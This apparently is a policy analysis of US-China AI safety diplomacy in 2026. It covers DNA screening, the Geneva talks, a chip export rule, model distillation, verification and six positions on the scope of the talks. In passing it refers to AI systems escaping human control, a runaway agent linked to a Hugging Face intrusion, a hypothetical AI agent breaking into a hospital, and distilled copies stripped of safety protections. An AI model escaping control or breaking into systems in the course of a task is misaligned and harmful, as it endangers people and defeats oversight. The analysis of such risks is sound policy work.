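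Screening is also easier to agree on than limits on models. It costs AI developers almost nothing, and each country gains from its own rules even if the other does nothing. American and Chinese experts have already jointly called for mandatory screening of orders and customers under each country's own laws, in the fourth point of the NTI and CACDA statement. The governments could compare how well their suppliers do in trials, as long as they kept the results for individual companies secret. The United States would have a stronger case for asking China to make screening compulsory if US rules covered every American buyer.

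## Why agreement is hard and how far it should go

Either country can start screening DNA orders on its own, but an incident channel needs staff in both countries, and a common test needs both governments to accept the same method. When American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI risks, in Geneva in May 2024, they soon began arguing about computer chips. That dispute has since got worse, and the two countries now also argue about who is copying whose AI models.

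### What happened in Geneva

The Americans came to Geneva with a large delegation and high hopes, according to four attendees who spoke to the Los Angeles Times. They wanted to discuss AI systems that escape human control. The Chinese delegates treated this danger as largely theoretical and quickly turned to US export controls, which Beijing regards as an attempt to hold China back.

Writing for Brookings, MacCarthy and Schonander blame the mix of delegates for the conversation's drift to politics and trade. They write that Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led a team of technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Politics and trade were presumably what the Chinese officials knew best.

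Chinese accounts show no such disappointment. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) calls the Geneva exchanges in-depth, professional and constructive, and says they covered technological risks, global governance and "other respective concerns". It dates the breakdown to early 2025, when the second Trump administration took office and the planned second round never reached the agenda. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, agrees with this account of the breakdown. He told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming team to continue the dialogue and that they didn't seem particularly interested.

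The accounts differ even on the meeting's main subject. MacCarthy and Schonander say it focused on military uses of AI, while the attendees remember a disagreement about runaway systems. Both could be true. The phrase "other respective concerns" is vague enough to include chips.

The staffing explanation is only partly convincing, because governments choose delegates to suit what they want to discuss. If Beijing came to Geneva to complain about export controls, diplomats were the right people to send, and a few more engineers would not have changed what the talks were about. Matching the delegations is still worthwhile, since technical staff will have to read each other's warnings. Trade officials chaired the September 2026 talks for both sides, which fixed the mismatch in rank, but neither is a technical expert.

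The Geneva talks also did less damage than the attendees' disappointment suggests. Six months later in Lima, the two presidents made their statement on nuclear weapons, which Sullivan called "a breaking of the seal". Nobody can show that the talks led to the statement, but the argument about chips evidently didn't prevent it.

### The suspicion of a trap

Sullivan's explanation for Geneva is that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". He adds that they were less convinced than Americans of the importance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Warnings about losing control of such a system therefore seemed abstract to them.

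Some Chinese commentary fits this description. Chen Xia, a columnist quoted by Asia Times (2026), argued before the September talks that Washington wanted global AI rules that would keep other countries at a permanent disadvantage. The Fudan analysis is calmer but also describes a contest over who writes the rules. It cites remarks by Bessent, the American negotiator, that the United States could discuss AI with China because it was ahead, and that it would spread American values through its standards. Anyone in Beijing who suspected a trap could use those remarks as evidence.

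But Sullivan's "any" is too strong. Shortly before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post that many observers read as China's conditions. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes it in translation. The first was to distinguish "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". The second was for the United States to first prove that any rules applied equally to its own companies. CCTV asked why Washington should want China to restrict its models before it had investigated Anthropic and subjected American companies to outside audits.

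These demands concern how to make rules, and someone who considered all safety rules a trick would have no reason to list them. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, also mentions a Chinese suggestion that the two countries jointly test, and perhaps regulate, AI abilities that could do grave damage. Help with biological weapons is one such ability. The suggestion does not commit Beijing to anything, but it is more ambitious than Bessent's exchange of best practices.

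Chinese views of the danger have also changed since Geneva. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that when Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, Chinese officials first suspected American hype or a pretext for restricting access. They then began to worry, she writes, that American firms would build powerful hacking tools, keep them from China, and leave Chinese networks exposed. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that Xi devoted one of the four parts of a July speech in Shanghai to AI safety.

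Americans are suspicious too. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts China's claim that it has little interest in AGI. He thinks it is simply behind because its companies lack computing power. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which China wins concessions by pleading that it is less developed, and the United States comes to regret the deal. The newspaper's examples are China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the cybersecurity talks under Obama.

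Both suspicions are weakest when a measure can't slow anyone's AI development. An incident channel limits no one's models, and an exchange of testing methods doesn't have to either. The CCTV post's first condition is also easier to meet for biology than for most subjects, because a terrorist with a pathogen is a security threat by any definition, while a model that writes cheap software is mostly a matter of competition. Hacking is much harder to classify because both governments do it.

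### The chip rule of 16 November

On 16 November 2026, the day Trump left for Asia, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips abroad. The United States already banned sales of its best AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still use them over the internet in data centres abroad, such as in Malaysia.

Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", an American measure of chips' combined power. That is roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The rule applies worldwide, and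 a data centre that later takes on a large Chinese customer will need permission then. Advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil also need a licence, as American officials fear dealers will divert them through these countries.

The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the same day.

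China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" that broke the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures "if the US persists", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, a Bloomberg story that also said the dispute might affect the AI talks. In the reported statements, neither ministry threatened to leave those talks. Beijing has stronger ways to retaliate than leaving them. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November, according to NDTV, and the wider trade truce lasts only until 10 January.

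The two governments have kept the chip dispute separate from AI safety before. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that export controls were not part of the New York talks on 20 September. Bessent proposed the alert system there, and within six days both governments had put the incident channel in writing. In Shenzhen, the Chinese side promised more cooperation on AI despite the new rule. This is fairly good evidence that the chip dispute needn't block a modest agreement, but much weaker evidence about an ambitious one, because Beijing has not yet had to give anything up.

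The separation is also hard to maintain because the same people work on both subjects. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting of the chip rule, and Bessent pushed it through, according to a Politico report cited in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. Bessent also leads the American side of the AI Dialogue, so He Lifeng has to discuss shared dangers with the official who has just cut off China's access to rented computing power. This is another reason to let technical agencies run the incident channel.

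The Fudan analysis calls chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in AI talks. By that test, neither side looks especially sincere. Reuters reported in May that Washington had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's second-tier H200 chips each. Nvidia had delivered none by late that month, and in November Bessent complained of a "paucity of orders", according to The Straits Times. American rules require the chips to pass through the United States for testing before they reach China, and Chinese officials fear that somebody could tamper with them there. They might have the same fear about American software for testing models.

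### Copying models by asking them questions

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. A company that distills a rival's model needs fewer expensive chips because it doesn't have to develop every capability from scratch.

In April 2026 the White House science office accused foreign actors, mainly based in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, but did not say that Beijing had approved them. According to the Los Angeles Times, the office also warned in its memorandum that these actors deliberately strip out safety protections when they distil models. If that is right, distillation adds to the biological danger, because a copy could keep much of the original's knowledge of laboratory work without refusing dangerous requests.

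The quarrel grew in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model whose quality shocked Silicon Valley. Bessent said there was evidence that Chinese companies had built their models on American ones, and he raised the possibility of sanctions. According to Xiao, China's commerce ministry responded with accusations of double standards and "AI hegemonism". The Trump administration also considered action against Chinese open-weight models but held back after American technology companies objected, according to the Center for American Progress. China's national vulnerability database also reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using the model.

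Shared tests raise a practical problem as well as a diplomatic one. Testing a model and copying it both involve sending it many questions and recording the answers, so an American company that noticed a Chinese laboratory doing this might not be able to tell which it was. The two sides could limit the number of questions, because a few hundred would reveal a good deal about what a model knows about biology but would hardly be enough to train a competitor. They could also begin with open-weight models, which don't raise this problem.

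The incident channel should exclude distillation. Many proposals count the theft of a model as an incident, and American officials could argue that distillation is theft. But distillation happens over weeks and doesn't require a response within the hour, and the two governments disagree about whether it is wrong. If American officials used the channel to complain about Moonshot, Chinese officials would soon treat American messages as accusations.

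### Politics at home

Trump's statements give his negotiators little basis for an agreement. On 24 September, before he met Xi at the White House, he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). In Shenzhen, he opposed global regulation and called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A day later in Washington, he explained his "joint guardrails" with Xi by saying that super intelligence "may be too super", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

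The president may simply dislike rules he did not make. But an American official drafting a definition of "AI incident" has to guess whether the president would see requiring companies to report accidents as a guardrail or as a way to "stifle" the industry, so the safest choice is to leave that requirement out.

The cabinet is divided as well. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has favoured selling chips to China, while Bessent is more hawkish. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested Lutnick may have delayed some restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. The argument became public in November, when Jensen Huang, the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his ties to a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of working for Chinese intelligence.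 Beijing rejects the accusation.

Rush Doshi, who handled China policy on Biden's National Security Council, thinks this controversy drove the chip rule. Chen Hong, a professor in Shanghai, similarly told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that the rule was rushed out because of domestic pressure and power struggles between departments. If they are right, nothing China offered in the AI talks would have prevented the rule. The Chinese side may also read too much into the rule's timing, although Trump often threatens or takes punitive steps on technology just before such meetings, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

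Congress mostly pushes for tighter controls. In January, the House passed a bill on remote access to chips, ten months before the Commerce Department acted. Senators have proposed reviewing licences for chip sales, tracking chips after export, and compelling allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told NDTV that Democrats would probably press for stricter controls when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

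These bills allow talks about safety but make it riskier for an official to appear helpful to Beijing. If the United States notified China that an American company's AI agent had broken into a Chinese hospital, it would be admitting the break-in to a rival, and somebody in Congress would certainly ask who approved the notification. But Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Unless the United States were willing to stop alone, that would require much more cooperation with China than anyone in the administration has proposed.

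Chinese politics is harder to observe. Lee describes a split between security officials who distrust American chips and others who want faster development, and she thinks Beijing's slow approval of H200 purchases reflected that split. China also sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead, so it is likely to write rules for them while spreading them through the economy. Xiao concedes that Beijing has called for substantive technical talks without publicly stating an agenda, which has left Washington to propose most of the subjects.

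The Chinese Communist Party has its own reason to want warnings of AI incidents. The Center for American Progress argues that an AI system causing nationwide chaos could threaten the Party's rule, and that Beijing probably fears a mistake by an American lab more than one by Chinese companies, which it believes it can control. This explains why China might accept an incident channel, but it also gives Beijing less reason to restrict Chinese models.

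### No agreed way to check

The two governments have no agreed way to check whether each is keeping its promises about AI. How much this matters depends on the promise.

Either side can partly check an incident channel by sending a test message and timing the reply, but neither can check the reason for the other's silence. If Beijing sent no warnings for six months, American officials couldn't tell whether Chinese AI agents had caused no incidents or somebody had decided not to report them. They might find out later, as the Australians did with OpenAI, but only about incidents that affected their own networks.

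A promise to slow development would be far harder to check. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Bessent said on 8 September. Even if Beijing announced a pause, he would have no way to confirm it. Anthropic supports a coordinated slowdown only through a mechanism that is "lawful, verifiable, effective", and no such mechanism exists between the two countries.

Distrust also affects how each side reads the other's plain statements. China says it concentrates on practical uses of AI. Most insiders believe this, according to the Los Angeles Times, but Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment described Americans who wonder whether it is "a fake out for an AGI program hidden in the mountains somewhere". No published strategy could settle that doubt. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (Harding, 2026) reports that the US delegation had instructions to throw away anything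 its members had received or acquired in China after the May summit, and governments this wary of each other will not readily install each other's testing software.

The chip rule may produce some of the information that inspectors would need. Suppliers now have to keep records of how foreign data centres check who their customers are and who ultimately owns them. Anyone monitoring large training runs would also want to know who was using how much computing power. But Washington collects these records to keep Chinese companies out, and they don't cover data centres inside China. They could help with verification only if Beijing agreed to similar record-keeping at home.

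It is possible to say roughly which promises need checking at all. Let v be what a country gains from a safety measure even if its rival does nothing, and k what the measure costs it, including lost ground in the race. Let w be the extra gain if the rival does the same, and p the chance that the rival really will do so in return. The measure is then worth taking if:

v + p × w > k

A government should agree to a measure only if v + pw is greater than k, where v is the benefit of complying regardless of what the other government does, w is the added benefit if the other also complies, p is the probability that it will, and k is the burden of complying. DNA screening passes this test even if p is zero, because v alone is larger than k. For an agreement to keep the weights of a strong model private, suppose v is 3, w is 4 and k is 6, in arbitrary units. A government should then agree only if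 it is more than 75% sure that the other will comply. Verification matters here because it raises p. But if w is only 2, v + pw can't exceed 5, so even perfect inspections wouldn't make the deal worthwhile.

### Six positions on scope

People who want the talks to continue disagree about how much the talks should try to achieve, and some observers expect them to produce nothing useful. None of these people has said what evidence would change their mind, so the last column of the table is inferred from their arguments.

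| Position | Incident channel | Common biological tests | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacCarthy and Schonander: technical exchange without bargaining | Regular meetings, perhaps with urgent contact in between | Exchange of methods; no red lines yet | After a year of meetings, neither country tests differently |
| Triolo: crisis management with red lines | The centre of the arrangement | Needed, to show when a model crosses the biosecurity line | The two sides can't agree on a line, or ignore one that a model has crossed |
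| McGuire: agreements that constrain both, China more | Compatible, but only a first step | Could become a condition for release | Beijing refuses every constraint while chip controls tighten |
| Xiao: shared risks first, with political restraint | Named emergency contacts, then something more formal | A joint working group on evaluation | Useful talks take place straight after new sanctions |
| Center for American Progress: begin discussing a slower pace | A "red phone" for urgent warnings | A working group to explore joint testing | Another grave accident leaves both governments unwilling to discuss pace |
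| Sceptics | Little practical value | Vague promises at most | A prompt and accurate warning arrives during a political quarrel |

MacCarthy and Schonander take the Lima statement as their model. Each president already wanted people to control nuclear weapons, so the two sides negotiated only when and how to announce it. Sheehan calls this "parallel" action, in which neither country adopts a safety measure only because the other does. Under the rule above, this approach would limit the talks to measures where v is larger than k. It avoids the verification problem and suits tests of biological capability, which each country has good reason to run on its own models.

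It suits the incident channel less well. A government can test its own models whatever its rival does, but it depends on that rival to send warnings. MacCarthy and Schonander address this by suggesting "perhaps" a commitment to make contact about urgent events. That commitment is the most valuable part of their proposal and should not be optional.

Paul Triolo wants a mechanism for managing crises, with red lines on AI-enabled hacking, biosecurity, military escalation, stolen models and use by non-state actors. In May he also hoped that both governments had learned that using supply chains as weapons does more harm than good. The November chip rule suggests that Washington has not. His red lines could still work, but one on biosecurity would be of little use until the two countries can measure whether a model crosses it. Otherwise each would accuse the other's companies of violations. MacCarthy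 and Schonander accept that red lines might come eventually, after a period of confidence-building, so their dispute with Triolo is largely about timing.

Chris McGuire goes further by proposing limits on both countries' AI, with lighter ones for the United States, and tighter export controls to keep the American lead as large as possible. He argues that tighter controls would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety", and events from September to November mildly support him. The unequal limits are a bigger problem because the second condition in the CCTV post rules them out.

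His approach also depends on the size of the American lead, which Bessent believes is why China wants to discuss guardrails at all. But the Fudan analysis cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on a popular ranking in March 2026. CAISI later estimated that China was further behind, by eight months, though the gap may be smaller in biology. If the gap is small in the most dangerous areas, Washington has less leverage over the models it most wants to restrict.

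Xiao would begin with misuse by non-state actors and with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. Those are sensible first steps that neither government should find threatening. Xiao also asks both governments to avoid new sanctions immediately before a dialogue. But Trump and Xi met in May, September and November 2026 and expect to meet again in December. With meetings that frequent, some dialogue is nearly always about to begin, so the request would amount to a standing freeze on export controls. Washington won't accept that, and the September channel shows that Beijing didn't need it.

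The Center for American Progress proposed five results for the September talks. The governments set a date for another exchange and, at least on paper, created the "red phone". The AI passages in their statements do not define a genuine security threat, pledge to publish research on controlling AI, or include a presidential statement about losing control of it. The proposals rest on the premise that shared self-interest can substitute for trust. That was true for the undemanding measures, but shared self-interest has not yet led either government to discuss slowing AI development.

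One of its suggestions is still worth keeping. The Americans could open a session with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face intrusion and let the Chinese ask questions. The Chinese delegates in Geneva dismissed runaway AI as theoretical, but the intrusion is a real case, recorded in logs. The briefing would take little preparation, since OpenAI and outside investigators have already published reports, and it would be practice for the kind of explanation the incident channel is supposed to carry.

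The sceptics have been fairly accurate so far. Chen Xia predicted "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no American compromise on chips, which is close to what September produced. He also expected Washington's policy of containment to become more obvious after the congressional elections in early November. The chip rule followed within weeks, though the Nvidia affair explains its timing at least as well. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University thought the Shenzhen meeting was the friendliest of the year, but still warned against "excessive illusions". After the May summit, Andrew Harding of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, reached much the same conclusion about summits in general.

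Some people expect little from the talks, while others oppose them. The strongest opposition comes from the belief that AI is a winner-takes-all race, which Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies found widespread among American policymakers in May. For someone who believes this, any limit on American companies is a loss. But an incident channel doesn't slow those companies at all, and comparing test methods on a downloadable model hardly does. Someone who holds this belief has reason to reject a pause, and perhaps McGuire's constraints on American capabilities, but can still support answering a Chinese question about a runaway agent.

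For now, the talks should go a little further than MacCarthy and Schonander propose, but not nearly as far as McGuire. The two governments should promise to acknowledge each other's warnings within a fixed time, a promise either side can check, and should compare their biological tests on open-weight models. They should discuss chips and distillation in other meetings. A red line for the most dangerous biological capability is worth negotiating once testers in both countries can reach the same result on the same model, because until then neither side would know what the other was promising.
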